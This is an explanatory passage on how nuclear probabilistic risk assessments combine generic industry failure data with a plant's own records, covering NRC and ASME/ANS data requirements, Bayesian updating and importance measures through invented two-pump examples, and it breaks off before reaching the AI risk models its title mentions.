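# When a Nuclear Risk Assessment Must Update Generic Failure Data with a Plant's Own Record, and What AI Risk Models Could Borrow

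## What a probabilistic risk assessment is and who sets its data rules

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that lists the accidents a plant could have and estimates how often each would occur. For a nuclear reactor, the analyst starts from an upset, such as a burst pipe or the loss of outside power, and works forward through the equipment failures and operator errors that could follow it. Each path ends with either a safely cooled reactor or a damaged core. The frequencies of the paths that end in core damage add up to the core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor-year.

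That one figure is calculated from hundreds of smaller ones, such as how often a pump fails to start, how often a valve sticks, and how many days a year a diesel generator is out of service for maintenance. An analyst can draw on two kinds of data to estimate them. *Generic data* are failure estimates drawn from many plants or from published industry sources. *Plant-specific data* are the failures, demands and operating hours in the modelled plant's own records. Those records are nearly always sparse. Generic data are much more plentiful, but most of them describe equipment at other plants.

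In the United States, two engineering societies write the rules on when a risk assessment may rely on generic failure data alone and when it must include the plant's own record. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, endorses those rules, with amendments, in Regulatory Guide 1.200, the current version of which is *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020).

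Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), writing for the NRC's research office, considered why anyone needs PRA when there are real accidents to learn from, such as Fukushima Dai-ichi. They describe PRA as essentially a way of modelling systems, which differs from counting accidents. A worldwide count of damaged cores gives, at best, an average over all reactors. An owner can't learn from it which of the plant's pumps to worry about, or how much the risk would rise if one diesel generator were out of service for two weeks.

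### An example with two pumps

Suppose a reactor loses its normal supply of cooling water about once every ten years and has two backup pumps, either of which can cool the core alone. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The loss of cooling water is the *initiating event*, the disturbance to steady operation that starts the scenario. Core damage follows only if both pumps fail.

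A pump can fail in two ways, which engineers measure in different units. It may not start, which they measure in failures per demand, say 2 in every 1,000 attempts, or 0.002. Or it may start and then break down, which they measure in failures per hour of running. If the breakdown rate λ is 0.00005 per hour and the pump has to run for t = 24 hours, the chance of a breakdown in that time is 1 − e^(−λt). When λt is small, this is very nearly λt, here 0.0012. Adding the two probabilities gives each pump a 0.0032 chance of failing.

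If the pumps fail independently, the frequency of the whole scenario is

0.1 per year × 0.0032 × 0.0032 ≈ 0.000001 per year,

or about once in a million reactor-years. Each pump failure in this sum is a *basic event*, the smallest failure or unavailability to which the model gives its own probability.

That calculation assumes the two pumps fail independently. Suppose instead that 3 percent of pump failures come from a cause the pumps share, such as a bad batch of lubricant or the same mistake by the same maintenance crew. The probability that both pumps fail together from a shared cause is then 0.03 × 0.0032, or about 0.0001. This is about nine times the probability of two separate failures, and it raises the frequency of the scenario about tenfold, to roughly once in 100,000 reactor-years. The model must also include the fraction of time each pump is out for testing or repair, when it can't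 serve as a backup.

So even this toy plant needs four kinds of data: initiating events, component reliability, unavailability and common-cause failure. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the power industry, uses the same four categories in its guidelines for PRA analysts (EPRI, 2013).

Errors in these inputs can grow when the model combines them. The two pumps are the same type, so the analyst uses one failure-to-start figure for both. If that figure should have been 0.004 instead of 0.002, each pump's chance of failure rises from 0.0032 to 0.0052, and the chance that both fail independently rises by a factor of 2.6.

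A full PRA does this for many scenarios at once. The NRC divides the work up to core damage into seven technical elements. In five of them, analysts decide which upsets to consider, how much equipment is enough to cope with each, how the accident could unfold, which combinations of faults disable a system, and what the operators might get wrong. Another element, quantification, is the final calculation. In the remaining one, parameter estimation, analysts estimate the failure rates, the unavailabilities, and the frequencies of the initiating events.

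### Why one plant's record is too short

The plant's staff could not settle the pump figures from their own logbook, because it would record too few starts. Suppose they test each of the two pumps once a month, which makes 24 starts a year and 240 in ten years. At a true failure rate of 0.002 per start, they should expect about half a failure in those ten years, and there is a 62 percent chance that they see none. Dividing failures by starts would then give a rate of zero, which nobody would believe. A single failure would give 1 in 240, or about 0.004. That is twice the true rate, and an error of that size multiplied the example's result by 2.6. With no failures in 240 starts, a statistician could rule out only rates above roughly 0.012 with 95 percent confidence.

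The wait for a failure during running is even longer. If each test lasts an hour, the pair runs for a total of 24 hours a year. At a rate of 0.00005 failures per hour, or one every 20,000 hours, the plant would wait more than 800 years, on average, for its first failure.

Pooling ten years of data from a hundred plants with the same pumps and test schedule would give 24,000 demands and about 48 failures, enough for a decent estimate. But real plants buy pumps from different makers, draw water from different sources and maintain their equipment to different standards. The pooled figure averages over these differences, so any one plant's failure rate may be well above or below it.

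*Data Specialization for Plant Specific Risk Studies* (Apostolakis, Kaplan and colleagues, 1980) sets out a way to use both kinds of evidence. The method starts with the failure rates reported in the literature for a component and derives from them a generic distribution, a spread of plausible values. This distribution is the *prior*, which represents what is known before looking at the plant's own record. The method then uses Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence, to update the prior with the plant's data. The result is the *posterior*, a plant-specific distribution that goes into the risk model. The posterior stays close to the industry's experience when the plant has only a few demands on record, and moves towards the plant's own experience as the record grows.

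Bayesian updating became routine, and EPRI devoted a chapter of its 2013 guidelines to it. EPRI advises analysts to include as much plant history in the model as they can, and to use well-founded industry data where that history is missing or insufficient. The NRC likewise expects parameter estimates to combine different sources of data coherently, including applicable generic experience and the plant's operating history if it is of sufficient quality.

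That expectation doesn't specify which parameters need the plant's record or how much of that record is enough. A more detailed document, which the NRC did not write, covers both questions.

### The regulator, the standard and the reviewers

In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC committed to using PRA more widely in its regulation, as far as the available methods and data allowed. A PRA is a very large model, usually built by the plant's owner, so a regulator who plans to base a decision on it needs some reason to trust it without rebuilding it. The NRC's approach has three interdependent parts: its own position on what an acceptable PRA contains, a consensus standard with detailed requirements, and a peer review that compares the PRA with the standard.

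The NRC's position is fairly general. It covers the PRA's scope, technical elements and level of detail, and how closely it represents the plant "as built and as operated". The NRC's glossary includes performance data, such as component failure rates, in the meaning of that phrase. By this definition, a model that has the right pipes and valves but uses the average plant's failure rates does not yet fully represent the plant as operated.

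The detailed requirements come from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS), whose joint committee on nuclear risk management maintains the standard. The standard sets out what a PRA must achieve but mostly leaves the choice of method to the analyst. This is one reason for the peer review, in which qualified people who did not build the model judge whether the chosen method was good enough. They follow a procedure that the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, wrote and the NRC has endorsed.

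The NRC says that its regulatory guides do not replace regulations and that nobody has to comply with them. It will accept other methods if they give it a sufficient basis for its findings. The standard often uses the word "requirement", and the guide repeats it, but the NRC says it does not intend to create a legal duty by repeating the word.

A licensee that follows the guide gets a lighter review. NRC staff concentrate on the key assumptions and the peer reviewers' concerns, and do not review the underlying PRA in depth, though they can still audit and may look harder at novel or unusual requests. A licensee that departs from the endorsed documents must show either that its approach is equivalent or that the departure leaves the main accident sequences and contributors unchanged.

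According to the NRC's overview of its risk-informed guidance, *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, licensees of operating reactors have used the guide mainly for voluntary applications. An owner might ask the NRC for more time to repair a diesel generator before the plant has to shut down, or for permission to sort equipment by its importance to safety and treat it accordingly.

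For newer plants, federal regulations require the holder of a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, to have a PRA before it loads fuel and to upgrade it every four years. The regulations tie the scope of that PRA to the consensus standards the NRC has endorsed, so endorsement has legal consequences for these licensees even though the guide is optional.

### How the standard is built

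The standard covers a reactor running at power. The latest edition is ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024). "Level 1" is the analysis up to core damage. "Large early release frequency" is how often an accident would go on to release radioactive material rapidly, and without mitigation, before emergency measures could protect the people nearby.

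Separate parts of the standard cover failures inside the plant, internal floods and fires, earthquakes, high winds, external floods and other hazards. It explicitly excludes only deliberate hazards such as sabotage and terrorism, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ANS Standards Committee publishes joint ASME/ANS standard* (2024). The failure rates in a PRA therefore cover equipment failures and human mistakes, but not deliberate attacks.

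Each part has two levels of requirements. A *high-level requirement* states in general terms what a piece of the analysis must accomplish, and it applies to every PRA, whatever its grade. Each high-level requirement has several *supporting requirements*, which are the minimum needed to satisfy it. A reviewer checks these to decide whether an analyst has met the high-level requirement.

For data analysis, which has the code DA, there are five high-level requirements:

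- **DA-A** covers definitions. The analyst states what each parameter means, where the component begins and ends, and which probability model applies.
- **DA-B** covers grouping, that is, which components are alike enough to share one estimate.
- **DA-C** covers collection: choosing generic estimates, and gathering plant records that match the definitions and the groups.
- **DA-D** covers estimation, including how to combine generic and plant-specific evidence and how to express the uncertainty.
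- **DA-E** covers documentation.

DA-D1, for example, is the first supporting requirement under DA-D. Initiating event frequencies have their own requirements, under the code IE.

The order roughly follows the order of the work, and later steps depend on earlier ones. An estimate under DA-D is only as good as the match between the evidence and the definition that DA-C requires. If an analyst counts a pump's failed circuit breaker as a pump failure in the plant's record, but takes the generic rate from a source that counts breakers separately, the two figures measure different things, and no formula applied afterwards can correct the mismatch.

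### The Capability Categories

Some decisions need a better PRA than others, so the standard grades its supporting requirements. The NRC distinguishes the grades, called *Capability Categories*, by their scope and detail, their use of plant-specific rather than generic information, and their realism. Category I is the minimum that still addresses the requirement. Category II is current good practice, which the NRC defines as practice that is widespread in the industry, supported by publicly available analyses and accepted by the NRC. Category III goes beyond that. For data, the categories differ mainly in how many components the plant's own record must cover.

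Each requirement has its own grade, and there is no overall grade for a PRA. An analyst may reach Category II on most requirements and only Category I on a few, and whether that matters depends on how the owner plans to use the PRA. The NRC expects Category II to be enough for most applications and will accept Category I on some requirements for some of them.

Good practice can also be inadequate for a particular application. The NRC points out that PRA models don't normally include pipe failures, but an owner who wants to change the pipe inspection programme needs a model that does. The same reasoning applies to data, since a generic failure rate that does no harm in one application could determine the result of another.

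### Which edition counts

The NRC has endorsed an earlier edition of the standard, not the newest. ASME published the first version in 2002, for failures inside the plant. ANS followed with standards for external hazards in 2003 and for internal fires in 2007. The two societies merged the three documents in 2008, revised the combined standard in 2009 and 2013, substantially rewrote it in 2022, and published a lightly edited version of that rewrite in 2024.

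The third revision of Regulatory Guide 1.200, dated December 2020, endorses the 2009 edition of the standard. The NRC staff reviewed the standard item by item and recorded no objection, no objection with a clarification, or no objection subject to a qualification. Where they wanted changes, they marked up the text. For example, they changed "should" to "shall" in a provision on when an analysis team uses outside experts, reasoning that "should" sets no minimum. They also raised a threshold for calling a difference in the results insignificant, from 90 to 95 percent of the risk. An analyst who reads only the standard will therefore miss some of what the regulator expects.

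ASME/ANS removed Capability Category III throughout the standard in the 2022 rewrite and left it out of the 2024 edition. They explain that Category II already calls for refined and realistic analysis of the elements that matter most to risk. The committee welcomes analysis that goes further but sees no need to codify it in a standard meant to set minimum requirements. That seems reasonable, and it fits the NRC's expectation that Category II will usually be enough.

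The regulator's guide does not yet include the change. NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022), an early draft of a fourth revision, went before the agency's advisory committee on reactor safeguards in February 2022. It was marked as not having had management or legal review and not representing an official position. The NRC does not appear to have issued a final fourth revision. In March 2025 it said its staff were still planning the next technical revision, which it expected to endorse the 2022 edition.

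Until that happens, a licensee that uses a newer edition would presumably have to show how it corresponds to the older one, since the NRC asks for this whenever a peer review uses criteria it has not endorsed. The NRC still endorses the 2009 data requirements as its staff amended them, with all three Capability Categories.

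## Defining each parameter and collecting the evidence

The data requirements start with definitions because "pump failure" is too vague to count. A basic event in the model pairs a component with a *failure mode*, the particular way it fails. One valve might fail to open, open without a command, plug up or leak. As with the two pumps, the failure mode determines the unit of measurement. EPRI lists a valve's failure to operate per demand, and plugging, leaks and spurious opening per unit of time.

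The analyst then picks a probability model, which determines what evidence to collect. For failures per demand, the usual choice is the binomial model, in which every demand has the same probability of failure, and the evidence is x failures in n demands. For failures over time, it is the Poisson model, which has a constant failure rate, and the evidence is x failures in T hours. Both models assume that nothing important changes from one demand, or one hour, to the next. Much of the work on grouping and time windows is meant to make that assumption reasonable.

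It isn't always obvious which model fits. A standby pump that fails to start in a test may have broken at that moment, or it may have seized unnoticed weeks earlier. If pumps fail while on standby, the chance of finding one broken grows with the time since its last test. With a constant standby failure rate λ and a test every T hours, that chance averages about λT/2, as long as λT/2 is small. Doubling the test interval would then double the average but leave a per-demand failure probability unchanged, so the choice of model matters to an owner who wants to test less often. EPRI knows of no generally accepted way to divide failures between the two causes. Under the industry's guidance on changing test intervals, analysts treat all failures as time-related when the split is unknown.

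Definitions can also differ subtly. For turbine-driven pumps, a leading generic source gives one rate for breakdowns in the first hour of running and another for later hours, and EPRI warns that the later rate can be a hundred times lower. An analyst who applies the later rate to the whole run, without accounting for first-hour breakdowns elsewhere in the model, leaves out most of the breakdown risk.

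### Where the component ends

A *component boundary* defines which parts' failures count as failures of the component. The analyst has to use the same boundary in the risk model, the plant's failure count and the generic data source.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant has tried to start its diesel generators 200 times and three attempts went wrong. In one, the engine did not fire. In another, the engine ran but the output breaker, the switch that connects the generator to the plant, did not close. In the third, the fault was in the sequencer, which connects pumps and other loads to the generator one after another. If the boundary includes only the engine, the plant has 1 failure in 200 demands, or 0.005. Including the breaker raises the figure to 0.010, and including the sequencer as well raises it to 0.015.

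All three figures are correct for the same logbook, but only one can be compared with any given generic rate. NUREG/CR-6928, an NRC report on average equipment performance across the US industry, includes the output breaker in the diesel's boundary but leaves out the sequencer. An analyst who uses that report should therefore count two failures. Counting only the engine failure would give half the failure rate that the report's definition gives.

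A mismatch can also distort the model itself. If the generic failure rate for a pump includes failures of its circuit breaker, and the model has a separate basic event for the breaker, the model counts breaker failures twice. If the rate excludes breaker failures and the model has no event for them, the risk estimate omits them.

EPRI's general rule is to put a part inside a component's boundary if it serves only that component, and outside if other modelled components share it. A diesel's own small fuel tank, the day tank, is inside, while the pumps that refill all the diesels' day tanks are outside. The rule keeps a shared cause of failure, like the one in the two-pump example, from being counted as several independent failures. If the refilling pumps fail with probability 0.001 and the analyst includes that figure in the failure probability of each of two diesels, the model gives a one-in-a-million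 chance that lack of fuel stops both, when the real chance is one in a thousand.

Analysts have to compromise on how finely to divide the equipment. They normally treat a motor-operated valve as one component, even though maintenance records may list its motor, gearbox, switches, stem and disc separately, because few plants could supply a failure rate for every switch. Defining a component too broadly, though, hides which equipment is causing the failures.

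Peer reviewers have found mistakes in how parameters are defined. At one plant, the analysts had documented the component boundaries but had not defined the failure modes or success criteria, as DA-A2 requires. Another plant's model treated fans and heat exchangers as separate components, but NUREG/CR-6928 treats them as a single air handling unit, so the generic rate did not fit either one.

### Which components share an estimate

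A plant may have a hundred motor-operated valves and only a handful of failures. Pooling the valves gives a steadier estimate, provided they are alike in the ways that affect failure. DA-B1 calls for grouping components by type and, as far as the data allow, by how the plant uses them, such as whether they stand idle or run continuously and whether they handle clean or untreated water. Heat, humidity and vibration can also affect failure.

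Suppose ten of the hundred valves handle untreated river water and have together failed 10 times in 1,000 demands, while the other ninety, in clean water, have failed once in 9,000. The pooled rate is 11 in 10,000, or 0.0011, which is about nine times too low for the river-water valves and ten times too high for the rest. The two errors do not cancel out in the risk model, because different scenarios depend on different valves. In a scenario that needs two river-water valves to fail independently, the pooled rate understates the risk by a factor of about eighty.

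DA-B2 therefore forbids including outliers in a group. In the standard's example, an analyst must not group valves that are tested or moved frequently with one that is never tested and is unlikely to be operated. The untested valve would add neither failures nor demands to the pool, so the pooled rate would come entirely from the other valves. The analyst would then be applying that rate to a valve whose condition nobody knows.

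EPRI suggests finding outliers by calculating a rate for each system and comparing it with the plant-wide and generic rates. It treats a gap of two orders of magnitude as clearly too wide for pooling. That seems lenient, since a tenfold gap can already distort a scenario with two such valves. Statistical tests can help with closer cases. It is also worth asking the plant's staff about an outlier, since they may know that one pump has a history of trouble or that operators prefer to use it.

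Splitting a group leaves fewer demands to estimate from in each new group, and there may be no generic source for a group such as valves in river water. EPRI accepts that the analyst may then have to use the plant's data alone.

### Choosing a generic source

NukeWorker, an industry website, paraphrases DA-C1 as requiring analysts to take generic estimates from recognised sources. EPRI's first choice is the NRC's online database of operating experience, which updates the figures in NUREG/CR-6928. If the database has no suitable entry, analysts turn to older reliability studies and to handbooks from other industries, such as chemical processing and offshore oil.

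The component type, failure mode and boundary in the source must match those in the model. The operating environment, which EPRI takes to include the plant's testing and maintenance policy, should match too. If it differs, the analyst should usually reject the source. If there is no alternative, the analyst should state the caveat and test how much the result depends on the figure. EPRI also prefers publicly available sources that can be traced to actual maintenance records. It asks for at least 1,000 hours or 100 demands of experience, an expression of uncertainty and, if possible, at least one failure. The minimum of 100 demands is low, because a pump that fails twice in 1,000 starts would be expected to fail only 0.2 times in 100.

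The NRC has accepted nearly all the standard's rules on definition, grouping and collection as written. A table of the NRC staff's positions published by Sandia National Laboratories lists no objection to any supporting requirement under DA-A or DA-B, and an amendment to only one under DA-C. That requirement, DA-C15, covers the evidence an analyst needs before assuming that a crew could repair equipment during an accident. The staff thought that one plant's own pump repairs would probably be too few, and that the analyst would need a broader base of evidence.

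However, the staff took no position on nearly all of the documents that the standard cites, so an analyst can't defend a data source just by pointing out that the standard cites it.

### What counts as a failure

Most of the problems in plant records are not failures. Under DA-C4, an event is a failure if the component could not have done the job required of it in the risk model. EPRI sorts events into three grades of severity. A *catastrophic* failure suddenly ends a basic function, a *degraded* component has lost some performance, and an *incipient* fault will lead to something worse if nobody corrects it. The failure count includes catastrophic failures, but it includes a degraded component only if the component could not have lasted through the period the model covers, such as the 24 hours in the two-pump example.

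A dripping seal is therefore not normally a pump failure, but if a crew takes the pump out of service to replace the seal, the hours it is out count towards its unavailability. Many events that break a plant's operating rules are not normally failures either. For example, a pump that starts a little later than the plant's licence conditions allow may still deliver water well before the core needs it.

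EPRI's coding rules deal with several awkward cases:

- If a pump stops because another modelled component failed, the analyst charges the failure to that other component.
- A failure that the test itself caused does not count if the test conditions were harsher than a real demand would be.
- The loss of one of a diesel's two starting motors is not a diesel failure if the other motor can start it.
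- When one persistent problem causes several failures in a short time, DA-C5 has the analyst count them as one.

Some cases still require judgement. For example, a pump may trip for no apparent reason and later restart without any repair. One plant's written procedure counts this as a failure. EPRI's rules treat a fault that nobody can reproduce in later tests as a potential failure, with a best estimate that it was not an actual failure.

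Peer reviewers noticed a further problem at that plant. Its analysts looked for failures by starting from the records kept for the Maintenance Rule, a federal regulation that requires licensees to monitor the performance of important equipment. Those records might omit a trip of this kind, so the analysts could miss an event that their procedure told them to count. The reviewers knew of no actual failure that the plant had missed.

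The gap exists because the Maintenance Rule concerns whether the plant kept a function, whereas a risk model needs data on whether a component worked. If a valve's air-powered actuator breaks but an operator could open the valve by hand, the plant may record no loss of function, but the risk analyst should still count an actuator failure. The industry's shared equipment database can have the same gap, because some sites report only their functional and critical failures to it. EPRI therefore recommends checking both sources against the plant's maintenance work orders, which is slow.

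### Counting demands and hours

Each failure count needs a denominator, such as the number of demands on the component. Scheduled tests are the easiest demands to count. The analyst reads each test procedure, lists the components it exercises, and counts one demand on each component for every time the plant ran the test. A pump test also moves the check valves in the same pipe, so it counts as a demand on them too. A test counts only if it exercises the component as the analyst has defined it, so peer reviewers ask for evidence that someone has compared the test procedures with the component boundaries.

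Counting only scheduled tests misses some demands, because equipment also starts during planned maintenance, normal operation and real emergencies. Reviewers at one plant compared a count from scheduled tests with the demands the plant had recorded for an NRC performance indicator, which covers all these sources. The full count was 20 to 75 percent higher. With the same number of failures, the test-only count would make the estimated failure probability 20 to 75 percent higher. EPRI calls the test-only approach conservative but possibly unrealistic.

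Errors in the other direction are more worrying, because they make equipment look better than it is. A plant computer that logs every start will include the tests that follow repairs, and the analyst should remove these. Such a test checks whether the repair worked. If it didn't, the crew keeps working on a pump that was already out of service, and the model already counts that time as unavailability. So a repeat of the same fault does not count as a new failure, and neither does a fault that the repair itself may have caused. The test can't count as a demand either, because its successes would then add to the denominator while its failures were left out of the numerator, making the failure rate too low.

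However, if the test reveals a clearly different fault that could just as easily have appeared in a real emergency, the analyst counts it as a failure. EPRI also recommends counting several starts within an hour as one demand.

The analyst needs to count running hours with similar care. For a pump that runs whenever the reactor does, the reactor's operating hours may be a good enough count. But if the plant has two such pumps and can operate on one, crediting each pump with all those hours overstates how long it ran. If the plant alternates between pumps, the analyst needs the rotation schedule or the computer log. Standby pumps mostly run during tests, maintenance, shutdowns and restarts.

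For initiating events, analysts count only the time when the reactor is critical, meaning that it is sustaining a nuclear chain reaction. One example in EPRI's guidelines covers 14 calendar years and 111,520 critical hours, which is 12.73 reactor-critical years at 8,760 hours per year. To get a frequency per calendar year, the standard requires the analyst to multiply the frequency per reactor-critical year by the fraction of time the plant was at power, about 91 percent in this example.

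For unavailability, analysts count the hours a component is out of service. A component under test counts as unavailable unless an emergency signal would override the test automatically or an operator could restore the component promptly. EPRI, following industry guidance, accepts the operator exception only if the steps are written down, simple and virtually certain to succeed.

### Choosing the time window

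All these counts need a start date and an end date. The period normally starts where the previous data update stopped and ends with the latest month that has complete records, perhaps a month or two before the present.

Different parameters may need different data windows. For frequent events, recent years are the best guide. One plant left out everything before 1997 when it estimated how often its reactor tripped, because better maintenance and management had made trips much rarer. A rare event such as a small pipe break needs a long window, because a short one would contain no events. A maintenance window has to be long enough to include jobs done every five years. Replacing a pump may justify starting a new window, and analysts sometimes drop a plant's first years of operation, when new equipment fails unusually often.

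Each of these choices can be sensible, but an analyst could also move the start date to leave out an inconvenient failure. EPRI asks for a documented reason for every exclusion, and a much stronger one when the data are sparse. It also asks the analyst to pass these decisions on for sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the risk under different assumptions.

### A count for two pumps

As an invented example, suppose the plant with two backup pumps sets a three-year window for collecting data. In the risk model, each pump includes its circuit breaker. The maintenance files contain five entries that might describe failures to start or run.

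| Record | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, January: pump A does not start in its monthly test because its breaker stays open | One failure to start | The breaker is inside the boundary |
| Two days later: pump A does not start in the test after the repair | No new failure | It is the same fault under the same work order |
| Year 2: pump B has a leaking seal but keeps running | No failure | It would have lasted 24 hours; the repair time goes to unavailability |
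| Year 2: pump B gets no start signal because a shared control circuit fails | No pump failure | The model has a separate event for the circuit |
| Year 3: pump A starts two seconds later than its licence conditions allow | No failure | The core would still get water in time |

The plant computer logged 97 start commands. The analyst removes 7 of them: 4 tests after repairs and 3 repeat starts within an hour. Monthly tests account for 72 of the remaining 90, planned maintenance for 6, plant shutdowns and restarts for 10, and a real loss of cooling water for 2. The pumps failed to start once in these 90 demands. Over the same three years they ran for 134 hours without breaking down, which is far too short a time to estimate the breakdown rate.

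Dividing 1 by 90 gives a failure rate of 0.011 per demand. If the analyst had left the breaker outside the boundary, or started the data window in February instead of January, the failure count and the rate would both be zero. When there are no failures and no generic data, EPRI offers the option of using the *Jeffreys prior*, a starting distribution that carries very little information. It works roughly like adding half a failure to the record, and its estimate for x failures in n demands is (x + 0.5)/(n + 1).

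| Failures counted in 90 demands | Simple division | With the Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0055 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| 2 (if the late start counts) | 0.022 | 0.027 |

Even with this adjustment, one decision about one breaker triples the estimate. After including the 0.0012 chance of a breakdown while running, the same decision raises the probability that both pumps fail independently about sevenfold. If ten failures were already on record, an eleventh would raise the estimate by less than 10 percent.

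Analysts disagree on how to treat a count of zero failures. An older convention adds a third of a failure instead of a half, which would give 0.0037 here. EPRI cites a comparison of five methods in which that convention consistently gave the lowest estimates, yet some analysts consider it far too pessimistic for equipment that hardly ever fails and has seen little use.

Mistakes in the denominator change the estimate less in this example. Leaving in the seven unwanted starts would lower the simple estimate by about 7 percent, and counting only the monthly tests would raise it by 25 percent. EPRI likewise finds that uncertainty about demands and hours is usually small compared with uncertainty about failures, though the two together can sometimes change the estimate significantly.

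## Deciding when generic data are enough

The plant with two backup pumps has recorded one failure to start in 90 demands, a rate of 0.011. The pooled record of a hundred plants shows 48 failures in 24,000 demands, a rate of 0.002. The plant's rate is more than five times the pooled rate, and the analyst can put only one figure in the model. Supporting requirement DA-D1 governs the choice, and what it requires depends on the Capability Category the analyst is aiming for.

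### What DA-D1 requires in each category

In the 2009 edition of the standard, Category I lets the analyst use generic values for most of the model. The analyst needs plant-specific estimates only for events that represent something unusual about the plant's design or operation. If no such estimate exists for one of these events, the analyst may adapt generic information.

Category II requires the analyst to calculate a realistic estimate from both generic and plant-specific evidence for each *significant basic event*. Numerical thresholds determine which events matter enough to the result to count as significant. The analyst may keep generic values for the rest.

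Category III extended the Category II rule from significant events to all events. ASME/ANS dropped Category III in 2022, so no category in the newer editions requires the estimate for a minor valve to draw on the plant's own record.

Category II lets the analyst leave out the generic data after justifying that the plant's own record is enough to determine the value and its uncertainty. It has no similar exception for leaving out a plant record just because the record is short. If pump failures are significant at the two-pump plant, the estimate must include that plant's single failure in 90 demands.

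DA-D1 applies to hundreds of estimates, and analysts will miss a few. The NRC considers such a requirement met if analysts satisfied it for most estimates and the exceptions are isolated oversights, but not if an omission is systematic. In both cases, the owner must document the omissions and either correct them or show that they are irrelevant to the application.

### Why the NRC accepts only a Bayesian update

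The standard calls for combining plant-specific and generic data through a Bayesian update "or equivalent statistical process". NRC staff struck out the alternative on the grounds that no other approved process is available. They kept the requirements that the update weight each body of evidence according to its statistical significance and characterise the uncertainty.

Simpler methods get the weights wrong. Adding the two-pump plant's record to the industry's gives 49 failures in 24,090 demands, or 0.00203. The plant's record then barely affects the result, even if its pumps are worse than average. Averaging the two rates instead gives about 0.0066, but this gives 90 demands as much weight as 24,000. A Bayesian update avoids both mistakes by accounting for how much plants differ.

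The staff called this change a "clarification", their term for resolving unclear or ambiguous wording, rather than a "qualification", which they use when they have a technical concern. "Clarification" seems too mild, since deleting an option changes what an analyst may do. But the change probably had little effect on analysts' work, because Bayesian updating was already routine. The staff had taken this position by 2009 and kept it unchanged in the 2020 revision of the guide.

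### A record with no failures still counts

Analysts sometimes skip the update when the plant has had no failures because they think there is nothing to add. In a case that EPRI describes, peer reviewers called this unacceptable for Category II or III. They calculated that, for typical generic distributions, as few as 200 to 1,000 demands without a failure could halve the estimate. EPRI advises doing the update anyway unless there is a good reason not to.

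One such reason is that the new evidence is too slight to matter. EPRI gives the example of a component with no failures over a period equal to 5 percent of the experience behind the existing estimate. An update would lower the estimated failure rate by 4.8 percent, and the analyst might decide that this isn't worth the work. A failure in the same period would probably be worth including. In EPRI's example of a circulating water pump that fails while running, the generic evidence carries the weight of 1.655 failures, so one failure in such a period would raise the estimated rate by about half.

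An analyst who updates the estimates after every failure but ignores periods without failures will push them steadily upwards. The next update therefore needs to include the failure-free hours that the analyst skipped.

Keeping a generic rate that is too high can cause problems, even though the error makes the plant look more dangerous than it is. Owners use the model to compare equipment, so an inflated rate for one pump draws attention and money away from others. It can also affect which events count as significant.

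### Which basic events are significant

A basic event is significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is above 0.005 or its risk achievement worth (RAW) is above 2. FV is the fraction of the total risk that comes from scenarios containing the event. RAW is the factor by which the total risk would rise if the event were certain to happen.

Both have simple formulas. Let R be the core damage frequency and p the probability of the event. The scenarios that include the event contribute a·p, where a is how often everything else in those scenarios goes wrong. All the other scenarios contribute b. Then

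R = a·p + b

FV = a·p / R

RAW = (a + b) / R

Suppose the two-pump plant has a total core damage frequency of 0.00002 per year, or once in 50,000 years, including scenarios that don't involve the pumps. For pump A's failure to start, p is 0.002. Core damage also requires the loss of cooling water, which has a frequency of 0.1 per year, and the failure of pump B, which has a probability of 0.0032, so a is 0.1 × 0.0032 = 0.00032 per year. This gives an FV of 0.032 and a RAW of about 17. Both are well over their thresholds, so under Category II the analyst must combine the plant's 90 demands with the generic data.

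FV is high for events that contribute a lot to the current risk, while RAW is high for events that would greatly increase the risk if they happened, including some so unlikely that they contribute almost nothing now. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million and an FV of only 0.0001 has a RAW of about 101.

The thresholds apply separately to each group of hazards. In its comments on the fire requirements, the NRC explains that "significant" means significant to the fire risk, not to the plant's total risk. If fires account for a fifth of the total risk, a pump failure that contributes 1 percent of the fire risk contributes 0.2 percent of the total, but it still counts as significant in the fire analysis.

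### Can a bad generic value hide itself?

Before any update, p is the generic value, and FV depends on p, so the generic value affects whether it gets checked. If it is far too low, the event may look unimportant, and Category II then lets the analyst keep using it.

RAW provides some protection, because it hardly depends on p. Since b = R − a·p and a/R = FV/p,

RAW = 1 + (a/R)(1 − p) = 1 + FV(1 − p)/p.

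An event escapes the RAW test only if its RAW is 2 or less. That means a/R is at most 1/(1 − p), which is about 1 when p is small.

Now suppose the true probability is q instead of p. The event's true FV is then a·q/(a·q + b). Because a/R is no higher than about 1, this FV is at most about q/(1 + q), which exceeds 0.005 only if q is above about 0.005. So an event that neither test identified as significant can turn out to be significant only if the component really fails more than about once in 200 times.

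How large an error that takes depends on the generic value. In each of these invented cases, the event escapes both tests.

| Generic probability | FV | RAW | True probability that would bring FV to 0.005 | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 1.9 | 0.0056 | 56 times too low |
| 0.001 | 0.0009 | 1.9 | 0.0056 | 5.6 times too low |
| 0.004 | 0.0036 | 1.9 | 0.0056 | 1.4 times too low |

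An error in the generic value matters once it reaches roughly 0.005 divided by the event's FV. If equipment is assumed to almost never fail, the generic value has to be very wrong to matter. Ordinary differences between plants may not produce an error that large, but a mistake in the definition could. For instance, an analyst who confused a turbine-driven pump's failure rate in the first hour with its rate in later hours could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

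Such an error would often show up in the plant's own failure records. The chance of at least one failure in 240 demands is 74 percent if the true probability is 0.0056, but about 2 percent if the generic value of 0.0001 is right. Category II does not require an update for this event, but a quick check of the records takes much less work than a full update.

In the last row a modest error is enough, but the event would only just cross the threshold, and the total risk would be less than half a percent above the model's estimate. On this evidence the circularity looks tolerable, as long as only one value is wrong.

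#### When several values are wrong

The calculation changes one probability and holds everything else fixed, but an error in generic data often affects several events at once because components in the same group share one estimate.

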